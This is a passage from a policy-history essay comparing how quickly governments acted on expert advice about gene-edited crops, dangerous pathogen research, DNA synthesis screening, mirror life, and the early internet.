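Testbiotech, a German institute critical of genetic engineering, accused the advisers of treating precision as if it meant safety and called some of their arguments political. The criticism is partly unfair, because the advisers noted that unintended changes can be harmless and need case-by-case assessment. Later evidence also supported them on simple edits. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that gene editing causes the same types of unintended mutations as conventional breeding, but fewer of them.

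The advisers answered the Court's point about speed less convincingly, saying that precision mattered much more than the rate at which breeders produce new varieties. But if each edited variety were half as likely to have an unforeseen harmful effect, and breeders released four times as many, the expected number of varieties with such effects would double. EFSA's finding is about the risk per plant, so it does not settle whether faster breeding would increase the total risk.

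### Where the time went

The table dates the EU's steps from the advisers' statement.

| Step | Date | Months since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Chief scientific advisers call for a revision | 13 November 2018 | |
| Member states ask the Commission for a study | 8 November 2019 | 12 |
| Commission publishes the study | 29 April 2021 | 18 |
| Commission proposes a law | 5 July 2023 | 26 |
| Parliament and member states reach a deal | 4 December 2025 | 29 |
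| EU adopts the law | 17 June 2026 | 6 |
| New rules apply | 17 July 2028 | 25 |

The decision lag was 91 months to the adoption of the rules and will be 116 months, nearly ten years, by the time they apply. Counting from 2007, when national authorities first raised the question, would add 11 years, but for much of that time the law was uncertain and expert advice was divided.

The long middle stages produced some new evidence. For the European Commission's *Study on the status of new genomic techniques under Union law* (2021), officials consulted governments and interest groups and drew on EFSA's work. They reported that in certain cases gene editing carries the same level of risk as conventional breeding. An analysis published by BfN (2022), the German nature conservation agency, noted that the study concentrated on plants although it was supposed to cover animals and microbes too. The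 study's main message was still close to what the advisers had said 29 months earlier. The Royal Irish Academy's *European Academies of Science* (2020) reports that Europe's science academies had said much the same in between.

Nobody can measure the harm the delay caused, because there is no way to count the crops that breeders decided not to develop. The Commission's study mentions reports of damage to European research after the ruling, and says that most development was happening outside the EU.

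### What the new law changes

The *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) covers plants that breeders make by targeted mutagenesis or by adding genes from plants they could have crossed with the crop. It divides these plants into two categories.

Category 1 is for plants that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. The law limits the size and number of changes, but allows more changes in plants with more copies of their genome. EFSA had warned in 2012 that rearranged genes can bring new hazards, so lawmakers kept most plants with such genes out of this category. Once officials confirm that a plant qualifies, it is exempt from the GMO rules. All other gene-edited plants are in category 2 and still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a label.

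The old rules apply to both for now. The new regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but the European Commission still has to write the detailed procedures, and it opened a call for evidence on 31 August.

### The case against the advisers

Campaigners had several objections that more safety data would not have answered. In 2018, green groups wanted the EU to enforce its existing GMO law before rewriting it (Research Professional News, 2018). Robinson, in *Group wants to change EU's GMO legislation*, objected to scientific advisers pressing to change democratically set rules.

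Robinson has a point, because calling a law unfit for purpose assumes a view of its purpose, and the EU wrote the directive partly to give people a choice about what they grow and eat. In the terms Jonathan Birch used for SAGE, the advisers gave "normatively heavy" advice without an emergency to justify it. They did acknowledge that people's values "may lead to other options being preferred", and asked politicians to say so openly when they decided on those grounds.

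Under the new law, seed of category 1 plants must carry a label and the plants appear in a public database, but food made from them needs no label. Supporters argue that no laboratory could check a food label. Opponents can reply that this makes paperwork more important, and that shoppers already rely on paperwork when they buy organic food. The Commission's study found that document-based tracing systems had limitations too. Still, by requiring the seed label, lawmakers accepted documents as good enough for farmers, so leaving shoppers out was a political choice.

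EU organic rules prohibit GMOs. Growers told the Commission that taking gene-edited plants out of the GMO rules would severely harm their business and could damage consumers' trust. Lawmakers responded by banning both categories of gene-edited plants from organic production, though an accidental trace of a category 1 plant does not break the organic rules. This protects farmers from losing their certification because of a neighbour's pollen, but it does less for customers who want food with no gene editing at all.

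Many feared that patents on edited plants would stop breeders from using each other's varieties to develop new ones, as they usually can with conventional varieties. Farmers worried that they could infringe a patent if pollen carried an edited gene into their fields. The European Parliament's 2024 position included a full ban on patents for these plants, but Parliament dropped the ban in return for safeguards, according to the Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2025). Applicants must disclose relevant patents, and the Commission will oversee a voluntary code of conduct on licensing and assess the effects a year after the first products reach the market. These measures mostly collect information, so if patents do concentrate the seed trade in a few companies, the remedy would probably be another law.

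After the final deal, the main farm lobby, Copa-Cogeca, supported the law, while the organic movement IFOAM and Friends of the Earth criticised it over labels, safety and patents (Food Ingredients First's *European Council and Parliament agree on new rules for genomic techniques*). Governments were also divided, with nine national delegations planning to vote against the deal or abstain (Agence Europe's *Inter-institutional compromise on new genomic techniques has obtained qualified majority*).

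The delay could reflect a disagreement over values or politicians' neglect of the evidence. Disagreement explains the last 35 months before adoption quite well. Member states needed 20 months to agree on a negotiating position, and the talks with Parliament then took four rounds and 27 technical meetings. Disagreement explains the first 56 months less well, because there was no draft to argue about. The Commission may have moved slowly because it expected opposition, but it could have consulted people about patents and labels in 2019 just as easily as in 2022.

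### England's shorter route

The UK's standing committee on the subject, the Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment (ACRE), argued in 2013 that modern knowledge of genomes did not support regulating plants by the process used to make them. The Commission's advisers called for a revision of the rules five years later. But the UK could not change the rules on its own until it stopped following EU law at the end of 2020.

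The government opened a consultation in January 2021 and eased the rules for field trials in England in April 2022. Parliament passed the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act in March 2023. An organism counts as "precision bred" under the Act if its genetic changes could have come from traditional breeding or natural processes. ACRE advises ministers on whether each organism qualifies. The Act sets no numerical limits on edits, so it relies more on the committee's judgement than the EU's regulation does.

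The Act needed further regulations before anyone could sell the crops under it, and these took effect on 13 November 2025. That was 84 months after the Commission's advisers issued their statement, compared with 116 for the EU. England got ahead at the parliamentary stage because its government had a large majority and did not have to bargain with 27 countries. The next stage was slow, taking almost 32 months from the Act to working regulations.

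Moving quickly also meant giving less weight to objections. Most individuals who answered the 2021 consultation wanted to keep gene-edited organisms under the GMO rules, but the government went ahead with the change anyway. It did not require labels on the food. Scotland and Wales kept the older rules.

### Could the new rules date as quickly?

The EU's new rules are easier to update than the 2001 directive. The Commission can adjust the limits for category 1 as science advances, after consulting national experts, unless Parliament or the member states object within two months. US officials revised their recombinant DNA guidelines in a similar way, though the EU's procedure will be slower.

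The law only partly shifts to regulating plants by their final genetic make-up, as the news site EUbusiness described it, because the method used to make a plant still determines whether the law covers it. Edited plants with herbicide tolerance always go into category 2, even if they meet every other test for category 1. A plant given the same mutation by radiation would still be exempt from the EU's GMO rules, so identical plants can still face different rules, which was the advisers' concern in 2018. Herbicide tolerance is also the trait that the French farmers went to court about.

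The regulation also leaves out animals, fungi and microbes, because lawmakers thought there was less evidence on them. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2024) point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that edited farm animals and microbes still have no dedicated route to approval. The Commission cannot add them by updating the limits for category 1 and would have to propose another law.

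## How did advisers on synthetic biology and dangerous pathogens keep up?

The EU's crop advisers wanted lighter rules, but advisers on dangerous pathogens and synthetic biology (the design and building of new biological parts, genomes or organisms) more often asked governments for tighter ones. Governments were at least as slow to respond to them. In December 2006 a US advisory board recommended that federally funded scientists buy synthetic DNA only from companies that check their orders. A rule requiring this, enforceable with penalties, will take full effect in October 2027.

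### A commission that moved on

On 20 May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a US research organisation, announced a bacterium controlled by a genome its scientists had built chemically. President Obama asked his bioethics commission for advice the same day. Its 13 members delivered *New Directions* (Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, 2010) on 16 December, 210 days later.

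The commission recommended "prudent vigilance", which meant watching continuously for harms and reducing them as they appeared, rather than a moratorium or complete freedom for scientists (Scientific American's *US report sets ground rules for artificial life*). Its chair, Amy Gutmann, said that it would rely on existing structures rather than a new White House "czar". Fifty-eight environmental, public interest and religious organisations objected that the commission had ignored the precautionary principle and put too much faith in "suicide genes", which are meant to kill an organism that escapes (BioEdge's *Synthetic biology report under fire*).

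The commission made 18 recommendations, then turned to other subjects. The Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a think tank in Washington, tracked the recommendations and published a scorecard in February 2012, according to *The governance of synthetic biology* (2012). Fourteen months after the commission's report, the government had fulfilled none of them. *Synthetic Biology Policy Gets Dismal Score Card*, published by a campaign group, reported that seven had prompted no federal activity.

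Officials had done something on the other 11 recommendations, and some of the deadlines had not yet passed. But judging by its press release, *Presidential Commission on Bioethics Calls for Enhanced Federal Oversight* (2010), the commission had mostly asked for better coordination, continuing risk analysis, public engagement and ethics teaching. Officials could have started on most of this without waiting for Congress. The government created no new post or office, so nobody in it had the job of making sure the recommendations were carried out.

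### The bird flu papers

The US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a standing committee, in 2004. Its remit includes dual-use research, which is meant to do good but has results that someone could also use to cause harm. In June 2007 the board proposed that scientists and their institutions check projects for such risks. The government did not adopt a policy of this kind until 29 March 2012, in the middle of a public row.

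In autumn 2011, *Science* and *Nature* were each considering a paper on H5N1 bird flu, one from Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and the other from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin. Both teams had produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which suggested that similar viruses might spread between people. NIH had helped fund the work. Officials asked the NSABB to review the papers, and on 20 December the government announced the board's advice that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

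The board reversed itself 101 days later, on 30 March 2012. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's. In the meantime, a World Health Organization meeting attended mostly by flu specialists had favoured full publication, the researchers had revised their papers and clarified how dangerous the viruses were, and officials had briefed the board in confidence. The government had also failed to find a workable way to give the missing details only to people who needed them. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

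The board had good reason to change its advice, since some of the facts had changed. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, thought the new facts were not the only reason for the change. He complained that officials had chosen an agenda and speakers for the March meeting that favoured publication. Outsiders cannot easily assess his complaint because part of the evidence was secret. The board's first advice, to share details selectively, may also have failed because nobody had a practical way to follow it.

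The board's bigger problem was that it saw the work so late. The experiments were finished, reviewers had the manuscripts, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September, so the only decision left was what to print. If the government had adopted the 2007 proposal promptly, someone would have had to consider the risks much earlier, though they might well have let the work go ahead. The flu researchers reacted faster than the government. In January 2012 they announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of research, which lasted a year.

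### The funding pause and what followed

Although it remained a standing committee, the NSABB did not meet for nearly two years after the dispute, and in July 2014 NIH replaced 11 of its original members.

In the summer of 2014, government laboratories had a series of accidents, including one that may have exposed dozens of CDC staff to anthrax. On 17 October the White House paused new funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work that officials expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It halted 21 projects, 10 of which NIH later allowed to resume.

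The White House asked the NSABB for advice at the same time. The board took 19 months to give its recommendations, and the government took another 19 to act on them. As with recombinant DNA in 1974, pausing the research made the delay safer. This pause lasted much longer, though, and the scientists had not chosen it.

Under the policy of December 2017, a health department panel reviewed proposals for research likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. It reviewed three projects in about five years. The policy defined such research narrowly, and the panel saw only the proposals that the funding agency referred to it. In February 2022, officials asked the NSABB to re-examine the rules, and in January 2023 the board approved advice that called for a broader definition. On 6 May 2024, the government published a new policy that merged oversight of dual-use research and enhanced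 pathogens.

| Subject | NSABB's advice | Government policy | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use research | June 2007 | March 2012 | 57 |
| Gain-of-function research | May 2016 | December 2017 | 19 |
| Merging and widening the rules | January 2023 | May 2024 | 15 |

The decision lag became much shorter after the first policy. In 2016 funding was on hold until officials decided, which gave them a reason to finish. In 2023 they were revising existing rules, which is usually easier than writing new ones.

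Universities had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order defined "dangerous gain-of-function research" broadly and called for a strategy covering research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* noted that it was unclear whether the older distinction between dual-use and gain-of-function research would survive.

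For almost 15 months, laboratories could know that the government meant to forbid some research, but not exactly which research. NIH issued interim notices in May and June 2025, the second about suspending or ending dangerous gain-of-function work (NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)). The replacement policy came out on 28 July 2026, nearly 11 months late.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness arm, describes the new rules, which prohibit federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for certain international research. Before a project can start, everyone involved, from the scientist to the funding agency, must attest that it falls outside the prohibited categories. An independent body outside the government will review potentially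 dangerous work.

The new policy also changes how officials recognise a risk. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, written for a federation of biological societies, that earlier rules relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens, whereas officials now consider the possible consequences of the research. A list is easy to apply but goes out of date. Judging consequences can cover a pathogen nobody thought of, but two careful reviewers may disagree. ASPR presents the policy as a single clear standard replacing several subjective ones, which seems optimistic because judging consequences is also fairly subjective. Much will depend on the new review body.

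Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens* (2026) argued that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less ready for the next outbreak. The government replies that the policy still allows basic research and the development of vaccines and other countermeasures. But universities that have to sign an attestation may turn down work the policy permits, so how much of this research continues in practice depends on how cautious they become.

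### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many biologists order custom-made DNA from companies. These companies can check the requested sequence against those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Officials and scientists have favoured screening at this step because it is where a design on a computer becomes physical material.

The need to screen orders for synthetic DNA became widely apparent in 2002, when scientists in New York made poliovirus without starting from any existing virus. A few companies were already screening orders voluntarily. In June 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that all companies should. Two years later *The Guardian* reported that it had bought a tiny, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*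 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what the government did next.

In December 2006 the NSABB recommended mandatory common standards for screening DNA orders, and wanted federal funding to depend on buying from companies that met them. The advice came more than four years after the poliovirus work and 30 months after Church's proposal, though the board had existed only since 2004. It also asked experts to consider defining dangerous DNA by what it does instead of by a list of organisms.

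Congress had already made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime in December 2004, when this would still have been very difficult to do. The law's hasty definition arguably also covered the harmless virus used in smallpox vaccine. Companies feared that filling an ordinary order could make them party to a serious crime, and the NSABB wanted the law repealed.

A government working group began meeting in June 2007 and chose voluntary guidance over regulation. Its members reasoned that guidance would be easier than a law to update as the science advanced, and that it needed no new regulator. The Department of Health and Human Services published a draft, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers*, in 2009 and issued the final version on 13 October 2010, 46 months after the NSABB's advice. It was the first national guidance of its kind in the world,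 according to the legal review *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

The promised update, HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), came thirteen years to the day after the original guidance, which had become outdated as the technology changed. The guidance was easy to change, but it had no standing committee like the one that had kept NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines up to date, and nobody was responsible for changing it.

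Industry was quicker at first, and took several steps before the government issued its final guidance. Seven companies formed a consortium in 2006 to harmonise their checks, but it depended on volunteers and eventually lapsed. A group founded by German firms completed a code of conduct on 3 November 2009. Sixteen days later, five other companies, some of them very large, announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and a shared protocol.

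Voluntary screening has a commercial weakness, however. Epstein and colleagues describe how the price of DNA fell while checking a suspicious order still took an expert's time, so checks used up a larger share of revenue. Companies that screen carefully must compete with others that avoid the expense. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently. This uneven competition helps explain why many companies now ask for regulation, which is unusual.

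The White House adopted the NSABB's funding condition in OSTP's *Framework on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, published on 29 April 2024, more than 17 years after the board proposed it. President Biden's executive order on AI prompted the framework, because officials worried that AI would make biological designs easier to misuse. When President Trump withdrew that order in January 2025, the framework's standing came into doubt, and in May he told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

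The advisers took 18 months to respond. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that campaigns for such rules, describes the policy issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening tools, whereas the older system relied largely on companies vouching for themselves. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

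The policy does not bind private laboratories that take no federal money, or the companies that sell only to them. The next president could also withdraw it as easily as the last policy was withdrawn. It does require a review at least every four years, which would have prevented the thirteen-year gap, although NIST's part in it depends on funding.

| Place | Position in 2026 | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
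| United States | Policy issued in November, fully in force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding and their suppliers |
| United Kingdom | Guidance published in October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
| European Union | Law proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every company making or selling synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU |

The EU proposal goes furthest, with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue, but it has not been adopted. If the EU adopts it in 2027, it will have moved faster than it did on gene-edited crops. Governments disagree less about screening than about crop labels, which may help.

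In the US, senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in January 2026 to extend screening to the private sector, and the House also has a bill. Life scientists, technologists and former White House officials supported a mandatory system in an open letter published on 3 June and reported in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Mehta and Hopkins expect a US law to have effects well beyond the country, because US customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA and foreign companies that want their business would have to screen too.

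Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones and might shape the rules to suit themselves. They add that AI tools may produce harmful sequences that no list contains, so a law that relies on fixed lists could soon be obsolete. Other specialists note that ordering DNA is only one early step in a complicated process. These are reasonable arguments for writing the rules carefully and not expecting too much of them, but they don't justify a delay of two decades, during which the basic recommendation hardly changed.

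### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins from one form of amino acid and their DNA from one form of sugar. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made yet, would use the opposite forms throughout.

On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They published a technical report of about 300 pages alongside the article. They feared that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria and that natural predators might not keep them in check, so an escape could harm people, animals and plants across the world. They thought the capability was at least a decade away. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota,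 had stopped her own work towards a mirror cell.

Scientists warned about mirror life years ahead of any demonstration, and without a government asking them to. Almost every other warning in this history followed a laboratory result, a published paper or a growing number of patients. As in 1974, some of the scientists were giving up research of their own, which made the warning more credible. Lalitha Sundaram had argued the year before that scientists' habits and norms steer technology as much as formal regulation does (Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*). Mirror life is a good example, since the main restraint for now is that the relevant scientists have agreed not to try to make it.

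Scientists discussed mirror cells at the Asilomar anniversary meeting in February 2025, then at conferences in Paris in June and Manchester in September. That year, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating them. Like the gene-editing summits, the conferences and the committee had no power over laboratories.

Some scientists think the alarm is premature. The danger is inferred from how immune systems treat mirror molecules, and nobody can test it directly without creating a mirror organism. Sceptics also worry that restrictions would hinder useful research. Mirror molecules are promising as drugs because they break down slowly in the body, and they cannot reproduce. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", the paper that raised the alarm, agreed that this work should continue. The harder disagreement is over which steps between making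 mirror molecules and building a mirror cell to restrict. A restriction close to the finished cell may come too late, while a much earlier one would stop research with ordinary medical uses.

Existing rules fit mirror bacteria badly, since a mirror bacterium would match no entry on a list of known pathogens. The 2025 executive order defined dangerous gain-of-function research as enhancing an infectious agent or toxin, which does not obviously describe building a new kind of cell from scratch. The wider field of synthetic cells raises the same difficulty. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026), which proposes a national strategy for the field, describes a range from simple mixtures of molecules that cannot reproduce to self-replicating cells with genomes.

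Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, builds on that study and argues that oversight should depend on a system's properties, its intended use and where people will use it. Tucholski works for the National Academies, so the argument is partly a case for the institution's own framework, but it closely resembles what the NSABB suggested for synthetic DNA in 2006. If governments want to restrict mirror cells, the quickest way would be a condition on research funding, which would be easiest to impose while few laboratories could attempt the work. Like the new DNA policy, it would not cover privately funded work.

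## Who advised governments on the early internet, and what did they miss?

Unlike advisers on dangerous pathogens, who wanted governments to restrain a technology, advisers on computer networks mostly wanted governments to build one. The best of them said so years before most people had heard of the internet. In 1988 a committee of American scientists and engineers backed a national research network, and Congress wrote much of its advice into law in 1991. Advisers elsewhere were slower. In 1994, when the internet already had about 20 million users, a French adviser gave it about a page of a long report and a European panel gave it one paragraph. Hardly anyone foresaw that a few companies would dominate what people did online.

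### A network for researchers

The internet grew out of Arpanet, a network that the US defence department had funded since the late 1960s to connect research computers. By the mid-1980s several federal agencies ran their own networks, which were overloaded and poorly connected to one another. A committee of those agencies set out a plan for a better network in FCCSET's *Computer Networks to Support Research In the United States* (1987). Gordon Bell, who chaired the committee's networking subcommittee, had already asked for an outside review.

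The National Research Council, the operating arm of the US National Academies, gave the job to 18 people under Leonard Kleinrock, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. They held their last full meeting in April 1988, eight months after Bell's request. Some members were university researchers and others worked for companies such as IBM, AT&T and Pacific Bell.

The National Research Council committee's report, *Toward a National Research Network*, supported the government's three-phase plan. Agencies would first connect the existing networks, then reach smaller universities in the early 1990s, and build a much faster network by the end of the decade. But the committee thought officials focused too much on speed and had neglected funding and management. Most researchers used Arpanet for free, so nobody had a reason to ration their use. The committee proposed charging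 for access and including vouchers in research grants to cover the cost. Researchers could then choose between suppliers, which would make it easier for industry to take over. The committee expected about half a million users and a budget of $250 million to more than $1 billion a year.

The committee also admitted that it had "raised more questions than it has answered" (National Research Council) and wanted far more planning. Some of that planning came quickly, and by November 1988 a working group's *Critical Issues in High Bandwidth Networking* (Leiner, 1988) had listed the research needed for the third phase.

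Al Gore, then a senator, began drafting a bill after reading the committee's report, according to The IT Law Wiki. This account comes from Kleinrock, who had some interest in telling it. Gore first introduced the bill in 1988, and College & Research Libraries News' *Washington Hotline* reported that it was reintroduced in January 1991 with 18 co-sponsors. President George H. W. Bush signed the High-Performance Computing Act that December, 44 months after the committee's last meeting.

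The law followed the committee on several points. Under *15 USC 5512*, the network had to link research and educational institutions, government and industry in every state. Agencies were to buy commercial services where they could, and researchers could spend grant money on networking. Parts of the network were to run at a gigabit (a billion bits) per second by 1996, if technically feasible.

Mark Lottor, an engineer who surveyed the internet's addresses, counted about 56,000 connected computers in October 1988 and 617,000 three years later. The network grew elevenfold while Congress considered the bill, doubling about every ten months. The delay probably did little harm, because the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American research, was already upgrading its own backbone, NSFNET, the main long-distance links that joined smaller networks together.

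The most important result of the Act was Mosaic, a browser its advisers had not asked for. Programmers at the University of Illinois released it in 1993, and it made the World Wide Web easy to use. The Clinton White House pointed out that the programme authorised by the Act had funded Mosaic, and that people were using more than a million copies within a year. The 1988 committee could not have planned for a web browser, because Tim Berners-Lee did not propose the web until 1989, at CERN, the European physics laboratory.

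### An open network

As the NSF prepared to stop paying for the backbone, it asked for another study, and Kleinrock again chaired the committee. The National Research Council's *Realizing the Information Future* (1994) urged the government to adopt an "Open Data Network", meaning one open to all users, service providers and network operators, and open to change.

The committee pictured the design as an hourglass. The many kinds of wire and radio link are at the bottom, their many uses are at the top, and one simple service that moves bits from place to place is in the narrow middle. A start-up can use this service to offer video, for example, without owning the cables or asking their owner for permission.

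The committee doubted that cable and telephone companies would build such a network unless the government stepped in, because openness cost money and helped their rivals. The table compares the main advice from 1988 and 1994 with what happened.

| Year | Advice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Join up research networks and extend them to smaller universities | Largely done by the early 1990s |
| 1988 | Build a much faster research network by the late 1990s | NSF's new network opened in 1995 at 155 megabits per second, about a sixth of a gigabit |
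| 1988 | Charge users and give researchers vouchers | Universities mostly paid flat fees, and no general voucher scheme followed |
| 1988 | Plan for industry to take over | NSF retired its backbone in April 1995 |
| 1994 | Give companies incentives to build open connections to homes | Most homes first went online over ordinary telephone lines |
| 1994 | Put one body in charge of technical and policy oversight | The government never gave one body that job |
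| 1994 | Connect schools | Congress ordered discounts for schools and libraries in 1996 |

Education department surveys found that 3% of public school classrooms had internet access in 1994 and 77% in 2000, so the advice on schools did well.

The committee was right that openness depended on policy, though it did not allow for how much the old telephone rules would help. It looks too gloomy about the market because an open network reached the public without the incentives it wanted, but the government had in effect stepped in long before. Telephone companies had to connect any customer to any number, so anyone with a bank of modems could become an internet provider. Cable companies had no such duty, and when broadband arrived they could keep rival providers off their lines. Americans then argued for more than twenty years over "net neutrality", the rule that a network operator should treat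 all traffic alike. A federal appeals court struck down the latest version in January 2025.

Officials recorded little of their reasoning for handing the network to industry. In the interview *Remembering Netizens* (2022), the writer Ronda Hauben recalls an inspector general's report that criticised the lack of "reasoned" documentation for the change. Officials also dropped NSFNET's acceptable use rules without replacing them. Hauben opposed commercialisation, but the complaint about missing documents doesn't depend on her views.

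### Panels on the information superhighway

By 1994, politicians in many countries wanted an "information superhighway". Most pictured fibre-optic cable carrying films, shopping and video calls, which did not match the internet well.

Gérard Théry had run the French telephone administration in the 1970s, when it began developing Minitel, a small home terminal for looking up telephone numbers, booking trains and buying services, with the charges added to the phone bill. In February 1994 the prime minister, Édouard Balladur, asked him for a national strategy. His report, *Les autoroutes de l'information* (Théry 1994), proposed running fibre to every home and workplace. Théry called the internet a forerunner of the information superhighway but listed its faults: strangers could read messages, some messages never arrived, there was no directory, and companies had no good way to bill for a service.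 The internet's commercial services earned a twelfth of what Minitel's did. He concluded that in the long run the internet could not, on its own, be the world's superhighway.

The faults Théry found in the internet were real, and he accepted that its 20 million users proved demand was growing fast. His mistake was to compare revenues at a single moment. A business a twelfth the size of its rival catches up in under four years if it doubles every year and the rival stands still. He also judged the internet by how well it collected money, which was what Minitel did best. The internet had no central billing system, which was one reason people could add services to it so easily.

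In the 1997–98 session, an industry ministry official told the French Sénat that France lagged behind its main partners in everyday internet use, and suggested moving public services from Minitel to the internet. The French parliament's technology assessment office had noted in a 1997 report for the Assemblée nationale that even experts often underestimated the speed of change. Théry was right about fibre, which now provides most French home connections, but those connections carry internet traffic.

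The European panel took about six months to produce *Europe and the global information society* (European Commission, 1994). Martin Bangemann, a European commissioner, chaired the panel's 19 members, nearly all of them heads or former heads of companies, including Siemens, Philips and Olivetti. They described the internet as "so big, and growing so fast, that it cannot be ignored", noted its serious security problems, and suggested that Europe play a more active role in it. They devoted far more space to ten applications, from road traffic control to teleworking, and set a target of 10 million teleworking jobs by 2000. They favoured ATM, a switching technology that telephone companies were developing, for the backbone.

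The Bangemann report's main advice was to end telephone monopolies and let private investors build the networks. National leaders considered it at Corfu on 24 and 25 June 1994, according to CORDIS's *European Council considers Bangemann report*, and the European Commission (1994) issued an action plan in July. Most EU countries opened their telephone markets fully in 1998. Governments decided quickly partly because they had already agreed on much of this in 1993.

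The United States also had an advisory council. Officials planned for no more than 25 members, according to *United States Advisory Council on the National Information Infrastructure*, but Government Executive's *Blueprint For the Information Superhighway* (1996) counted 36 leaders from business, labour, education and other fields. President Clinton gave them two years. In that time, Lottor's count of connected computers rose from 2.2 million in January 1994 to 9.5 million in January 1996.

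The National Information Infrastructure Advisory Council published its final report, *A nation of opportunity* (1996), in January and dissolved on 13 February. On 8 February, Clinton had signed the Telecommunications Act, the largest change to American communications law in about sixty years. The Act regulated what people put online, which the council had advised against.

In Britain, the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee published *Information Society: Agenda for Action in the UK* in July 1996, when the internet's importance was already widely recognised. The peers gave much of their attention to who would be able to use it, including through schools and libraries. These were sensible concerns, but the report came more than a year after the American internet backbone had passed to industry. Lords committees choose their own subjects, so the peers could have started sooner.

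### Rough consensus and running code

While these panels met, engineers were making most of the technical decisions. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) began in 1986 as a small meeting of government-funded researchers and soon let anyone take part. People join as individuals, and most of the work happens on public mailing lists. A group writes a draft, others criticise it, and the chair decides whether there is "rough consensus", meaning that the group has dealt with the serious objections even if some people still disagree. Under the rules of the 1990s, a proposal could advance only after at least two teams had independently written software for it and shown that their versions worked together.

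The phrase comes from David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who sat on both of Kleinrock's committees. In 1992 the internet was running short of addresses, and a small senior board proposed a replacement based on a rival set of standards. Many engineers were furious that the board had not consulted them, and Clark told that summer's meeting, "We reject: kings, presidents and voting."

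The OSI standards, which competed with the internet's own protocols, came from international standards bodies and had government support. From 1990 the US government required its agencies to buy equipment that supported OSI. It dropped the requirement in 1995 because the internet's protocols already worked and almost everyone used them. That year US networking officials adopted a formal definition of the internet built around those protocols (Vermeer, 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*).

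The process was fast because the people giving the advice also wrote the software, so there was almost no gap between advice and decision. It worked less well when everyone had to change at once. The engineers chose a new address system in 1994 and published the standard in 1995. The central stock of old addresses ran out in 2011, but only about half of Google's users connect using the new addresses today. Nobody had the power to order network owners to switch, and those who switched early gained little until others followed.

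### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between computers. It spread by exploiting flaws in common software and guessing weak passwords. Morris had tried to limit repeat infections but did it badly, so copies piled up until machines stopped working. People at the time guessed that it infected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet.

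Months earlier, Kleinrock's first National Research Council committee had called the spread of viruses through the network "a growing risk" and pointed out that some local networks sent passwords unencrypted. It wanted security to be a priority in planning.

Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue worked out how to stop the worm within about a day, but many sites had disconnected themselves and could not receive the instructions. Officials and researchers met on 8 November to review what had gone wrong. Before the end of the month the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had paid for much of the early network, set up a permanent response centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Its staff took reports of security flaws, worked with manufacturers on fixes and published warnings. Other countries and companies formed similar teams, and in 1990 several of them founded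 an international forum to share information.

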